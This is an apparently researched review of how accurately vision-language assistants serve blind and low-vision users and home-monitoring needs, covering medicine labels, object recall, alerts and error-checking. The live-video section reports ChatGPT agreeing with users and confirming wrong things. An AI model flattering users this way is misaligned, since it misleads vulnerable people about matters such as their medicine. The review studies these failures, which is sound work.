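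Rarity is a plausible explanation, since assistive devices appear in far fewer web photos than remotes do, but the objects may also have been harder to tell apart by sight. The scores are approximate because another language model graded each reply on a three-point scale that allows partial credit. The questions also contained hints. One asked what type of "assistive measuring device" appeared in the video, and someone who just asked "What is this?" might have got worse answers.

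The language of the question also made a large difference to accuracy. The researchers translated 500 VizWiz questions into 34 languages. Qwen2-VL did best on the translated questions, scoring 45%, compared with 62% on the original English set. PaliGemma fell from 76% to 17%, partly because it often replied in English. The true drops may be somewhat smaller, since about 16% of the translations checked in seven languages contained errors.

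To test abstention, Karamolegkou and colleagues wrote 882 questions about 98 of the cluttered videos. A third were about the features of objects, a third about positions, and a third about things the video didn't show. For the last group, the expected answer was always that the video didn't contain enough information.

The models scored between 56% and 78% on questions about features, between 46% and 64% on positions, and only 8% to 18% on absent things. For instance, when one model was asked what was written on a parcel, it answered "Amazon", but the reference answer was that the video didn't contain enough information.

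Part of that result may come from how the researchers marked the replies. Their guidelines for these questions include examples such as "Is there an X in the image?", where X is absent. "No" is a sensible reply, but the reference answer was still "not enough information", so a model could lose credit for being right. The scores therefore don't show that models guessed more than 80% of the time. The "Amazon" answer doesn't have this problem, because the model invented the content of a label.

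The researchers then told the models to reply "Not enough information" when the video didn't contain enough information to answer a question. All seven improved on the questions about absent things, but most still scored 50% or less. MiniCPM-V-2.6 and Phi-3.5-Vision improved dramatically, but they also began to give this reply to questions they could have answered from the video. All seven models are small and date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results apply more to local assistants of that period than to the large models behind current apps.

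### Live video

A live video assistant lets people move the camera and ask again, which could reduce errors from bad photos. Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, observed eight blind or low-vision people using ChatGPT's live video mode, which OpenAI had released in December 2024. The participants identified objects, compared similar items, read labels, and found their way around unfamiliar places indoors and outdoors.

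ChatGPT worked well when the scene was still and the camera had a clear view of the information needed. One participant held up three chocolate bars and asked which had the most cocoa, and ChatGPT correctly compared the percentages on the labels. It also helped a man who had been blind from birth tilt a label away from the light, then read the text to him.

It was less reliable about distances and positions, and it didn't accurately remember what the camera had shown earlier. It also tended to agree with the user, so it sometimes confirmed things that were wrong, which is risky with questions like "Is this my medicine?" The study describes these failures but gives no counts or error rate.

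*I Can See Forever!* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates on VisAssistDaily, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as locating household objects, finding a cane, reading a book, climbing stairs and getting into a vehicle. Three people wearing blindfolds tried the tasks in English and Chinese. With GPT-4o, they succeeded in 93% of the English tasks and 94% of the Chinese ones. The rates were 55% and 73% with Zhipu, a Chinese app, and 53% and 61% with the open model VITA-1.5.

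In the household task, which tests whether a model can recognise and locate everyday objects, GPT-4o succeeded every time in both languages. VITA-1.5 scored 50% in English and 100% in Chinese. Differences that large suggest each figure is based on only a few attempts. Even GPT-4o made spatial mistakes, such as telling one tester that a cane was on the right side of a room, near a black chair, when it was on the left.

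A task can succeed despite some wrong answers, because the person can ask again or feel around for the object. Success also depends on the person. In a second study, Zhang and colleagues had five visually impaired volunteers and three blindfolded sighted volunteers use Zhipu. On the set tasks, the visually impaired volunteers succeeded 79% of the time on average and the blindfolded ones 100%. On tasks the volunteers chose themselves, the averages were 75% and 93%.

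Eight people are too few to establish the size of this difference, and one of the visually impaired volunteers was 90. But sighted people know how a camera frames a scene and what a typical room looks like, which may help them even when blindfolded. The 93% for GPT-4o came entirely from blindfolded testers, so it may be too high for blind users. The volunteers also complained that Zhipu confused similar objects, such as different types of cup, and described things that weren't there.

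### Medicine labels and pills

Medicine labels can be hard to read correctly because the print is small, the bottle is often curved, and many packages look alike. One wrong digit can change the dose. Several of the tools carry warnings against relying on AI alone to read medicine labels, but 39 of the 86 people in the product survey (45%) said they mostly or almost always did so.

Often the photo doesn't contain the answer. Garg and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Nathan Davis, Bo Xie and Danna Gurari found that only 46% of 265 VizWiz photos of medicine packages were legible. VizWiz leaves out prescriptions, so the figure may not apply to pharmacy bottles labeled with a patient's name.

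When so many photos are illegible, declining to answer can matter more than reading labels accurately. Suppose 100 people each send one photo like these, and a model reads 95% of the legible labels correctly but names a medicine every time. It misreads about 2 of the 46 legible labels and guesses at the other 54. Raising its accuracy on legible labels to 99% would prevent about two wrong answers, while declining the illegible photos would prevent 54 guesses. Some of those guesses might be right, since a familiar package can be recognisable from its colours, but the user couldn't tell which.

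Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite a test in which two older tools, Seeing AI and the OrCam reading device, recognised every word on flat printed material such as magazines, but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. Current models are surely better, but in the diary study GPT-4o still gave participants wrong doses, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg. The study doesn't report how many questions were about medicine, so we can't tell from it how common these errors were.

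The product test includes two photos of a box of Mucinex Expectorant. In one, the box was blurred and turned by 90 degrees, and the edge of the frame cut off half of the "M" in the name. All four models failed to identify it, although the rest of the label was visible. In the other, the box was still blurred and turned, but the whole "M" was in view, and three of the four models identified it. A blind person would have no way of knowing that part of the letter was outside the frame.

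AI had given some survey respondents the wrong names for their medicines. One said it gave "completely different names of medicines than what is printed on the packet". Another noticed that a prescription was taking far too long to finish and called the pharmacy to check. A third realised the model had named a medicine they had never had.

A November 2026 test, reported in *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?*, looked at a related task, reading handwritten prescriptions on a phone. The developers replaced two small text-only models with Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model that could reread the lines from the image. Reading improved, but most of the gain came from rotating the cropped lines of text before the software read them, a change made at the same time. On prescription lines, rotation alone lowered the share of wrong characters by 36.7 percentage points, with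 an uncertainty range of about 16 to 54.

Turning the image the right way up may therefore improve results more than replacing a small model. But reading handwritten prescriptions is a different problem from reading printed packages, and Qwen2-VL dates from 2024. None of these studies tested whether a model can identify a loose pill, and none gives an error rate for medicine labels in blind people's photos.

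## How reliable are models that watch a home or recall what happened in it?

Someone who asks where they left their medicine this morning depends on what a camera recorded at the time, and a son waiting for an alert depends on the system noticing the event. Neither can take another photo, as a blind person can when they doubt an answer about one. Most tests of recall and monitoring use staged recordings, AI-generated videos or simulations, but one study took a wearable camera into older people's homes.

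### Finding lost objects at home

*MemPal* (Maniar, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested a memory aid with 15 people aged 62 to 96. Three had mild cognitive impairment, and four more felt that their thinking or memory had declined. Each wore an iPhone on a neck mount and could ask aloud where something was.

MemPal builds a written log of what the wearer handles. When the software detects a hand in view, it arranges nine frames in a three-by-three grid and sends it to GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI. GPT-4V names the object in the hand and describes the activity and the background. The software stores this text with the time and the room, and in normal use it keeps no pictures. Each frame takes up only a ninth of the grid, so small objects lose detail before the model receives them.

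To answer a question, the software looks for entries with the object's name and returns the newest. If no name matches exactly, it retrieves the ten most similar entries, and a language model answers from those. If the software still can't locate the object, it replies that it isn't sure.

For the test, participants placed 20 everyday objects, including medication and a remote control, around their homes, half of them hidden. Forty minutes later, participants had up to three minutes to find each object. They had no help with about a third of the objects, heard MemPal's answer for another third, and saw a picture of the last sighting for the rest.

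MemPal's spoken answers were correct in 66 of 92 cases (72%), and its pictures were correct in 28 of 53 (53%). Accuracy for individual participants ranged from 29% to 100%. Maniar and colleagues attribute most of the errors to misidentified objects, which they report in 22 of 92 cases (24%). But 66 of the 92 spoken answers were correct and 20 gave the wrong room, which leaves only six, so some of the 22 misidentifications must come from the picture trials. Across all 145 trials, the misidentification rate would be 15%.

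When MemPal's spoken answer was right, participants found 97% of the objects and searched 1.1 rooms on average, compared with 81% and 1.9 rooms when they had no help. When the researchers included the trials in which MemPal was wrong, the improvement in objects found was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.054), although participants still searched fewer rooms. The memory task was also easy, because participants had put the objects away themselves less than an hour earlier.

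### How one wrong name leads to several wrong answers

The study counts an object as misidentified if the system named it correctly at one moment and wrongly at another. Such errors are a particular problem for a system that returns the newest entry with the right name.

Suppose the woman in the earlier example takes her medicine container from a kitchen shelf at 8:00, and the model logs it correctly. At 8:10 she puts it on the sofa arm, and the model logs it as a remote control, perhaps because the object people leave there is usually a remote. The log now produces three different errors.

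| Question | Answer from the log | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Where is my medicine? | In the kitchen, at 8:00 | The answer is out of date, because the newer entry has another name |
| Where is the remote control? | On the sofa arm, at 8:10 | The object on the sofa arm is the medicine |
| Has she touched her medicine since 8:05? | No | The log contains the event under the wrong name |

The first answer is the hardest to doubt because it gives a real place and time, and the container was there. She might conclude that someone has moved it.

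Storing a name makes wrong answers occur together, though it does not by itself make them more common. Suppose a model misnames the container in 10% of sightings, and the family asks five questions about it in one day. If the model looked at a new picture each time and its errors were independent, the chance that all five answers were wrong would be 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five answers depend on one stored name, the chance is 10%. The average number of wrong answers is 0.5 either way. In practice, errors on new pictures of the same object wouldn't be fully independent, but a change of angle or light gives the model another chance to name it correctly. If the stored name is wrong, asking again repeats the mistake, and the consistent answers may make it more convincing.

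The wrong name can also affect later entries. MemPal gives GPT-4V a description of the previous activity along with each new set of frames, because this context usually helps. If that description has the woman holding a remote control, the model may be more likely to call the next dark object in her hand a remote too. Maniar and colleagues did not measure this effect.

Because MemPal deletes the pictures, neither the user nor a better model can later correct an object's name if it is wrong. The researchers chose a text-only log to protect privacy, and most participants were comfortable sharing their activity log with carers and doctors. Several still wanted pictures as well as spoken answers, partly because a picture can show exactly which drawer an object is in. A picture would also let them notice naming errors, such as an object with a lid that was logged as a "remote control".

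A system can rely less on names by comparing how objects look. *ItemCompass* (Cheung and Tang, 2026) describes a wearable camera that sends images to a computer, which records where objects are in the home. The software includes a re-identification network, a model that estimates whether two images show the same item. This could link the container on the shelf to the one on the sofa arm even if the object detector gave them different names. But a spoken request for "my medicine" will still fail unless at least one of the linked entries has the right name.

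### Questions about hours or days of video

MemPal's test covered 20 objects and less than an hour of memory. *SuperMemory-VQA* (Alam, Siam and colleagues, 2026) tested longer periods with 52.9 hours of egocentric (first-person) video. Ten people recorded it with Meta's Aria research glasses while they cooked, cleaned, played games and talked in a simulated home. They followed loose scripts, and three of them recorded on several days.

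The benchmark has 4,853 multiple-choice questions, such as where the wearer left the black scissors. Each question has four options: a correct answer, a vague one, a wrong one and "unanswerable". The questions are hard to answer from their wording alone. A text-only model given 1,017 of them without video got 23.8% right, about the same as random guessing.

A model can't take in days of video at once, so the researchers used two systems that select what it receives. Video-RAG searches the speech transcript, any text visible in the video and a list of detected objects. It gives the model the best matches along with 32 frames from the most relevant half-hour. EgoButler has a model describe the video in 30-second pieces and then summarises these descriptions by hour and day, so the model that answers the question gets only text.

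The table shows three of the ten models. The F1 score for answerability measures how well a model distinguishes between questions that can and can't be answered from the video.

| Model | Accuracy with Video-RAG | Accuracy with EgoButler | Answerability F1 with Video-RAG | Answerability F1 with EgoButler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 61.0% | 54.1% | 83.9% | 71.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 53.2% | 42.6% | 67.4% | 43.5% |
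| GPT-5.4 | 52.3% | 48.0% | 78.3% | 71.7% |

Gemini-3-Flash had the highest accuracy with both systems, and it judged answerability much better than Gemini-3.1-Pro, a larger and generally more capable model. The larger model's main problem was that it chose "unanswerable" too often. It did so for 70.9% of the questions that the video could answer, compared with 39.9% for Flash.

These abstention rates probably come from the tests with EgoButler, because Flash's F1 score with Video-RAG, 83.9%, is too high to fit them. A model that wrongly rejects 39.9% of answerable questions has a recall of 60.1%, so its F1 score can't exceed 75% (2 × 0.601 / 1.601) if answerable questions are the positive cases.

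This is the opposite of the guessing that blind users encountered. One likely reason is that the test encourages abstention by offering "unanswerable" as an option. The other is that the answer may be in the recording but not in the material the model receives. Video-RAG's 32 frames from half an hour of video are about 56 seconds apart, so they can easily miss someone swallowing a pill. "Unanswerable" is then the correct reply based on the frames the model received, but the benchmark marks it wrong. The score therefore measures the whole system, including the search, not just the model's judgement.

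Caution did help with some questions. In examples that Alam and colleagues selected, Gemini-3.1-Pro rejected questions about objects or events that the video didn't show, while Flash invented specific details. A user might prefer Pro for "Which pill did I take?" and Flash for "Where are my scissors?" But the examples are too few to show how often Pro's caution helps.

The comparison may also favour Flash slightly, because the researchers used it to write the captions on which they based the questions and to produce EgoButler's hourly and daily summaries. People then checked the questions, which should limit the effect, but Flash may still perform better with its own wording.

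Even a correct log can leave out what the user later needs. A caption may describe a kitchen accurately but omit a small object on the counter because nobody has asked about it yet. Accuracy averaged 46.6% with Video-RAG and 41.4% with EgoButler across all ten models. This fits the idea that summaries lose useful details, although the two systems also search differently. Alam and colleagues found that summaries often reduced repeated actions to phrases such as "some items". That would be enough to recall that someone was packing a bag, but not whether a person took one pill or two.

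### Recognising what someone is doing

To answer "Has she taken her pills?", a model must recognise an action as well as an object. Chakraborty, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *LLAVIDAL*, argued that video models were bad at this because they had learned mostly from web videos, such as sports clips and film excerpts. Those videos usually show the action well and in a clear sequence, whereas someone cooking at home may stop to answer the phone or drink some water.

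LLAVIDAL was trained on 100,000 generated questions and answers about 16,343 videos, each made by joining short clips of everyday actions. This training helped it choose the right action in 58.8% of multiple-choice questions about Toyota Smarthome, a collection of home-activity videos, compared with 40.8% for the earlier model Video-ChatGPT. On a second collection, the gain was smaller, from 56% to 59%. These models are from 2024 and much weaker than current ones.

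The results for individual actions are more relevant today. Adding information about the person's body position raised the score for "taking pills" by 15.2 points over video alone, with similar gains for drinking from a bottle, can or glass. Information about objects helped more with sitting down or watching television. Body position probably helps with pills because a pill takes up very few pixels, while the movement of a hand to the mouth is much larger. But a model that relies on the movement may also mistake eating a sweet or a piece of fruit for taking a pill. Even when the action is clear, the model still needs to recognise the container correctly to tell them apart.

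### Noticing when someone needs help

The systems above answer questions, but a monitoring system must also decide when to speak. In *Omni-Life*, Hong, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve versions of live AI assistants, which receive sound and video continuously and can speak without being asked. The test uses 400 short videos of everyday situations. The assistant needs to respond at least once in 290 of them and should stay silent throughout the other 110.

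Of the 400 videos, 123 are real and 277 are AI-generated. Generating videos let the researchers include falls and other dangers without putting anyone at risk. They note that generated videos may show events more clearly than real life does, which would make the test easier.

At the start of each video, the assistant received written instructions on what to watch for. To get a video completely right, it had to give every necessary response, with the right content and within a set time, and say nothing else. The best assistant did this in 13 of the 290 videos that required help, or 4.48%. The table compares four assistants with the average of four people who took the same test.

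| | Completely correct, of 290 videos that need help | Correct and on time, of 555 necessary responses | Silent throughout, of 110 quiet videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 53.10% | 62.34% | 91.82% |
| MOSS-VL | 4.48% | 5.77% | 82.73% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 3.79% | 3.42% | 93.64% |
| Gander | 2.07% | 1.08% | 99.09% |
| JoyAI | 0.00% | 20.00% | 0.00% |

The scoring is strict. One extra remark fails a video, some responses are due within two or three seconds, and people got only about half of the videos completely right. But the gap between people and models is too large for strictness to explain. In the 70 videos about health and caregiving, no assistant got more than two completely right, and Gemini 3.8 Live got none.

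The assistants failed in different ways. Gander almost never spoke, so it had a near-perfect record on quiet videos but was nearly useless when someone needed help. JoyAI gave more correct responses than any other model but also spoke in every quiet video. A buyer who looked only at the quiet-video results or only at the number of correct responses could choose a very bad monitor.

Gemini's low score came more from failing to reply than from poor vision. In live use, it gave no reply during or after 83.8% of the moments that called for one. When Hong and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about what an assistant should say, it chose correctly 78.25% of the time.

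Some failures involved recognition. In one video, a child is choking while the mother gives first aid, but the model AURA described the child as still eating and smiling. In another, JoyAI counted twelve cups on a tray that held three, because it kept adding to its count. An assistant that counts pills this way could report an overdose that never happened.

Another model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, recognised a fall in a bathroom and responded in time, but its advice was unsafe. It told the listener to clean up the water at once and help the man to his feet, when the right advice was to avoid moving hastily and call for emergency help.

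Hong and colleagues then tried repeating the task instructions during the video. With a reminder every five seconds, Gemini's share of correct and timely responses rose from 3.42% to 20.54%. Its unwanted responses also rose, from 0.57 to 5.16 per minute of time when it should have been silent, or roughly one every 12 seconds. Even the original rate would mean about 34 unwanted responses in an hour when it should be silent, though rates from short clips may not hold for that long.

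Accepting responses up to ten seconds late helped less, raising the share of correct responses by at most 5.95 percentage points for any model. Most failures were missing or wrong responses rather than late ones.

These results apply directly to live voice assistants but only loosely to home cameras such as ELLO, which have more time to respond and may use separate software to detect falls. The scoring also has some error, because a language model graded each response against a written reference without access to the video.

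### When a safe scene looks dangerous

Most of the assistants in Omni-Life were too quiet, but an earlier study found the reverse. *Better Safe Than Sorry?* (Choi, Lee and Song, 2025) tested 14 open models on 100 pairs of AI-generated images. One image in each pair shows an emergency and the other a similar but safe scene, such as a person who needs resuscitation and a resuscitation class with a mannequin. The models had to classify each scene as dangerous or safe.

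The 14 models recognised 70% to 100% of the emergencies but also called 31% to 96% of the safe scenes dangerous. All of them got the same ten safe scenes wrong. Larger models were not reliably better. An eight-billion-parameter model had the lowest false-alarm rate but missed a fifth of the emergencies.

Mistaking one thing for another, such as a mannequin for a person, caused only about a tenth of these false alarms. In 88% to 93% of them, the model described the scene correctly but exaggerated the risk. For example, one model warned that a child's shirt could be a choking hazard. Better object recognition would therefore prevent only a small share of these false alarms.

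The models look worse on these images than they would in an ordinary home, because every safe scene was designed to resemble an emergency. The 14 models are also older, and none came from the main commercial services. But similar scenes do occur. Choi and colleagues mention two incidents in October 2023, in New York and Seoul, in which people made the same mistake as the models and firefighters responded to a fireplace video on a television.

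The two studies put different demands on the models, which may explain why one found that they react too much and the other too little. Choi and colleagues asked about danger in every image and allowed only two answers, while Omni-Life left the assistants to decide when to speak. When Hong and colleagues prompted the assistants repeatedly, several also began to respond far too often. A home-monitoring company that asks "Is anything wrong?" about every clip should expect more false alarms but fewer missed events than one that waits for the model to raise an alert.

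### Noticing what did not happen

A missed dose is harder to detect than a fall because there is no event to see. *HelpMeOut* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of error in simulated household tasks, including making coffee, doing laundry and managing medication. Its 20,000 episodes contain no video. The monitor receives the name of the task, a description of the room and the person's actions in a formal notation, one step at a time. It must report whether something has gone wrong, when, and what kind of error it was.

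The researchers based the errors on studies of people with stroke, brain injury or dementia. In their simulation, each part of a task has an activation level:

$$u_k = \theta_{\text{goal}}\,(1 - \theta_{\text{decay}})^k + \epsilon_k$$

Here *k* is the position of that part in the task, *θ*_goal is how strongly the person holds the goal in mind, *θ*_decay is how much that weakens with each further part, and *ε* is random variation. If the level falls below a threshold, the simulated person skips that part. For the impaired profile, *θ*_decay is 0.20, so the average level drops by a fifth with each part, and the person is more likely to forget later ones. Other times the person does the wrong thing, such as stirring coffee with a fork.

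Skipped parts account for 5,346 of the 12,746 errors, or 42%. A monitor can't confirm that a part was skipped until the person declares the task finished, because people do things in different orders and may still come back to it, and people at home don't make such declarations. If the woman may take her pills at any time between 7:00 and 10:00, the lack of any recording of her taking them by 8:30 isn't evidence of a missed dose. By 10:00 it is some evidence, but only if the camera had a clear view of her the whole time.

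Wang and colleagues tested specially trained monitors, rule-based systems and leading language models. All performed poorly and often missed the point at which a task went wrong. Some rule-based systems detected unfinished tasks at the end but couldn't identify the type of error. The language models had trouble locating errors and raising the alarm in time. Since the monitors received a perfect list of actions and objects, misrecognition can't explain these failures. A real camera system would have the same difficulty and would also misidentify some objects.

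MemPal includes a simple version of this kind of monitoring. A carer or user can enter a task, such as turning off the stove, and a language model reads the last two minutes of the log to decide whether the person has done it. The model can only answer "y" or "n", so it can't report that the camera's view was unclear. In a trial with eleven of the participants, the feature worked for 28 of 33 reminders. In four of the five failures, it had detected no activity.

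### Why most alerts can be false

An accurate monitor can still produce mostly false alerts if the event it watches for is rare. Suppose the woman should take 30 doses a month and misses two. A camera system detects 90% of missed doses and wrongly flags 10% of the doses she takes. In an average month it sends 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 true alerts and 0.1 × 28 = 2.8 false ones. The share of alerts that are true is

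$$\frac{0.9 \times 2}{0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 28} = \frac{1.8}{4.6} \approx 39\%$$

So about six in ten alerts are wrong, even though the system correctly judges about 90% of all doses. The accuracy figures are assumptions, and none of the studies above measured them for medicine. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | True alerts per month | False alerts per month | Share of alerts that are true |
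|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.8 | 2.8 | 39% |
| The system detects every missed dose | 2.0 | 2.8 | 42% |
| The system flags only 1% of the doses she takes | 1.8 | 0.28 | 87% |
| She misses ten doses instead of two | 9.0 | 2.0 | 82% |
| She takes six doses out of the camera's view, and the system counts them as missed | 1.8 | 8.2 | 18% |

Cutting the false-flag rate to 1% more than doubles the share of alerts that are true, while detecting every missed dose barely changes it. Alerts from the same system are also far more likely to be true for someone who often forgets her pills than for someone who rarely does. If a company tested its product on equal numbers of missed and taken doses, 90% of the alerts would be true, but the share would be much lower in a family's home, where missed doses are less common.

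Days without an alert are more reliable. In the original example, the system stays silent for 25.4 doses a month on average, and she has taken 25.2 of them, or 99%. She takes 93% of her doses overall, so the absence of an alert raises the probability that she took a dose only from 93% to 99%. The remaining 0.2 doses a month are missed without an alert, or one every five months. More missed doses may go unnoticed if her son gets so many false alerts that he starts to ignore the true ones.

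Safe scenes that look like emergencies can also make most of a model's alerts false. In Choi and colleagues' test, the model with the fewest false alarms recognised 80% of emergencies and flagged 31% of the safe scenes. If a home produced nine such scenes for every real emergency, only about 22% of that model's alerts would be true.

The last row of the table is another example of an unanswerable question. The camera has no evidence about the six doses she took in another room, so calling them missed is a guess. If the system listed those six as "not seen" and sent alerts only for the doses it could judge, it would send 2.2 false alerts instead of 8.2, and 45% of its alerts would be true. The son would still have to ask about six doses a month, unless another device, such as a pillbox sensor, had recorded them.

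## Can the people who depend on the answers notice the errors?

*Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) found that blind and low-vision people caught only about half of an object recogniser's mistakes, even when they were looking for them. At home, the 12 participants photographed 15 packaged foods and drinks with a phone app, listened to the name it gave each item, and judged whether the name was right. They then went through all 15 again.

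The app was a simple image classifier that the researchers had trained on those 15 products, so it could misrecognise an item but couldn't invent a description. When its confidence was low, it returned "Don't know" and the participant took another photo. The table shows the average results per participant.

| | Participant accepted the name | Participant rejected the name |
|---|---|---|
| The app was right | 21.8 | 0.8 |
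| The app was wrong | 3.7 | 3.2 |

On average, participants caught 49% of the errors, but this varied widely between people. Checking helped somewhat, since 86% of the names participants accepted were right, compared with about 77% of all the names. But they felt certain or very certain about 84% of the errors they missed and 90% of the correct names they accepted, so their confidence gave them little warning of a mistake.

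Practice made the participants faster but no better at catching errors. In the second round they decided in 4.2 seconds on average, down from 6.8. They caught 46% of the errors, down from 51%, which is not a significant difference. Eight of the 12 still said that errors weren't hard to identify.

Hong and Kacorri attribute the low detection rate to products that share a shape, texture and weight, such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke. One participant easily caught a mix-up between diced tomatoes and chicken broth, because broth is more liquid. Another noticed a mistake only when the app called both cans of sparkling water "apricot", because she knew the set contained one apricot and one mango. At home, however, she might own two cans of apricot.

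The participants also knew which 15 products to expect and that some of the names would be wrong. In everyday life, people often don't look for errors. The researchers asked about 20 participant-app pairs, and in nine of them the participant never checked the app's results. People could therefore notice well under half of the errors in ordinary use, although a study of 12 people and one simple app is too small to give a general rate.

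Participants reacted very differently to "Don't know" than to a wrong name. After 119 of the 216 "Don't know" replies, they turned the object to show the camera another side. They knew something had gone wrong and had a sensible idea of what to try next.

### Which checks work for which objects?

Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, asked 26 blind people how they verify their apps' output. The interviews took place in autumn 2023, when all 26 used the older app Seeing AI and only seven used Be My AI.

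People often notice an error because it contradicts something they already know. One man knew that "Heetos" had to be Cheetos. Another participant used Be My AI in a familiar bar and recognised that some of the brands it listed weren't sold there. A plausible error is harder to notice, such as when the app Seeing AI read the date "10/01" on a work document as October 1st instead of January 10th.

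People can identify many objects within reach by touch or sound. An app described one item as possibly an ice pop or an ice cream bar, but the participant could feel through the cellophane that it was corn on the cob. Others shake cans to tell beans from tomatoes.

Participants also ask sighted people, especially when a mistake would matter. Asking can confirm a correct answer as well as expose a wrong one. One teacher doubted Be My AI's report of a vending machine in the staff room until a colleague confirmed it was there.

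Users can't always identify errors by comparing apps. When two apps described the same room, one mentioned a clock and the other a hat, and the participant couldn't tell which, if either, was right. Agreement between apps is also weak evidence that a description is correct if they run the same model.

The table adds some household cases to those from the interviews. Smell is the least studied of these checks, and Hong and Kacorri mention it only in passing.

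| Check | An error it can catch | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | A medicine container described as a remote control | Two medicine boxes of the same size and shape |
| Shaking and listening | Broth described as diced tomatoes | Two bottles of similar tablets |
| Smell | An open jar of garlic described as turmeric | Sealed packages and tablets with little smell |
| Prior knowledge | A brand name that doesn't exist | A believable but wrong dose or date |
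| Another photo | A name based on half a label | A mistake that the model repeats in good photos |
| A second app | A word that only one app misread | Apps that run the same model |
| A sighted person | Almost anything visible | Private documents, or times when nobody is available |

A blind person holding the medicine container would know at once that it wasn't a remote control, but could easily miss a mix-up between two boxes of tablets, which is the more dangerous mistake.

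People may also misjudge why an answer is wrong. According to *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), participants often blamed their own camera aim or lighting when an app made a low-stakes mistake. This is a reasonable first guess, since bad photos cause many errors. But someone who always blames the photo may never learn that the model also makes mistakes with good ones.

### What checking costs

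Checking an answer takes time, and listening to one takes longer than reading it. In *Say It My Way* (2026), Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues at the University of Maryland studied 418 conversations between 11 blind people and Be My AI, 55 in a lab and 363 during ten days of everyday use.

In the everyday conversations, the median user typed or dictated 10 words and received 160 in reply. A reply of that length takes just over a minute to hear at an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, although many blind people listen much faster. The median conversation had three turns, and the longest had 21.

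Part of the delay came from the app's design. Be My AI described the whole photo before the user could ask anything, and six of the 11 participants considered this a serious limitation. One woman was photographing her home to find her TV remote. She wanted the app to tell her briefly when the remote wasn't in the picture, so she could move on to the next photo.

Repeated questions add to the effort. In a university article about the study, Robinson (2026) describes a man who photographed his sausages about four times to find out whether they were done. He would have preferred to be told, for example, to stir them and wait another five minutes.

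Most conversations were much easier than this. The researchers sorted 286 of the 363 into a group of short exchanges, with a median of two rounds, in which users reported getting what they needed. Another 53 were fairly short but unsuccessful, and 24 were long, with a median of 10.5 rounds and mixed results. These figures rely on users' own reports, which can't include errors they never noticed. A few participants accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs.

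When the first photo didn't contain the needed information, or the app couldn't read it, sending more photos solved the problem in 66% of cases.

Asking the same model again is a weaker check. One participant asks about colours several times and trusts an answer that stays the same, but a model can repeat a mistake. Another participant doubted a price of $699.90 for a dog bed and asked whether the label read $69.99. The app then gave the right price, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had examined the photo again or just agreed with him.

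### Why people accept known errors

Because these checks are so slow, it can be reasonable to accept some mistakes. One of Hong and Kacorri's participants said Seeing AI sometimes got the name of a canned soup wrong, but not "wrong enough to call it wrong". At worst, the participant probably ate a different soup than planned.

Many people also value doing these tasks without help. Most of the 12 participants in the same study reviewed their photos without a sighted person, and only three asked someone nearby. Privacy is another reason to avoid asking for help, and more than half of the people Garg and colleagues surveyed would use only AI when privacy mattered most. Without the AI's imperfect answers, these users may have to share a private letter or wait for help. Requiring a sighted person to confirm every answer would take away much of what they gain from the tools.

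Experienced users often adjust their trust to the task. One of Alharbi and colleagues' participants advised beginners to play with the apps and learn their strengths and weaknesses, but not to rely on them. In the Maryland study, two participants left identifying medicine to sighted helpers, but the product survey found that others trust AI with it. But knowing that an app sometimes makes mistakes doesn't reveal which answer is wrong, so even a careful user needs some sign of doubt in the answer itself.

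### Does it help to show doubt or disagreement?

Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested whether blind people notice more errors when they can compare several descriptions. Three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each described nine difficult images three times. For each image, 15 blind people received one description, a list of all nine descriptions, or a combined version that noted where they agreed and disagreed, and named any claims that seemed unreliable.

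| | One description | List of nine | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Incorrect claims rightly flagged, in total | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims rightly flagged, in total | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Claims wrongly flagged, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

The paper's main result is that people flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the combined version, but that count includes opinions and wrongly flagged claims. The number of incorrect claims they rightly flagged rose even more, from 7 to 63, but nine descriptions also contain more mistakes than one. The experiment therefore shows that people noticed many more problems, but not what share of the errors they caught.

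Disagreement between models is most useful when it's about something the person can check. The models disagreed about whether a medicine bottle was square or round, and one participant said he could settle it by holding the bottle. But comparing descriptions can't expose an error that all the models make, and it can cast doubt on a correct detail that only one of them mentions. Some participants found the longer versions overwhelming, and 13 of the 15 said the full list contained too much information.

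People can also take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy. One participant considered a description of a chart very reliable because it didn't use words like "perhaps", although the models had made serious factual errors about that chart.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested expressions of doubt with 210 people who had no visual impairment. After reading recorded conversations in which a person told GPT-4.1 which puzzle piece to place, the participants decided whether to accept the model's move. The researchers varied what the participants received, and most couldn't see the model's board, so they had to judge from its message.

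| What participants received | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with doubt added to about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with doubt added where the model was unsure | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

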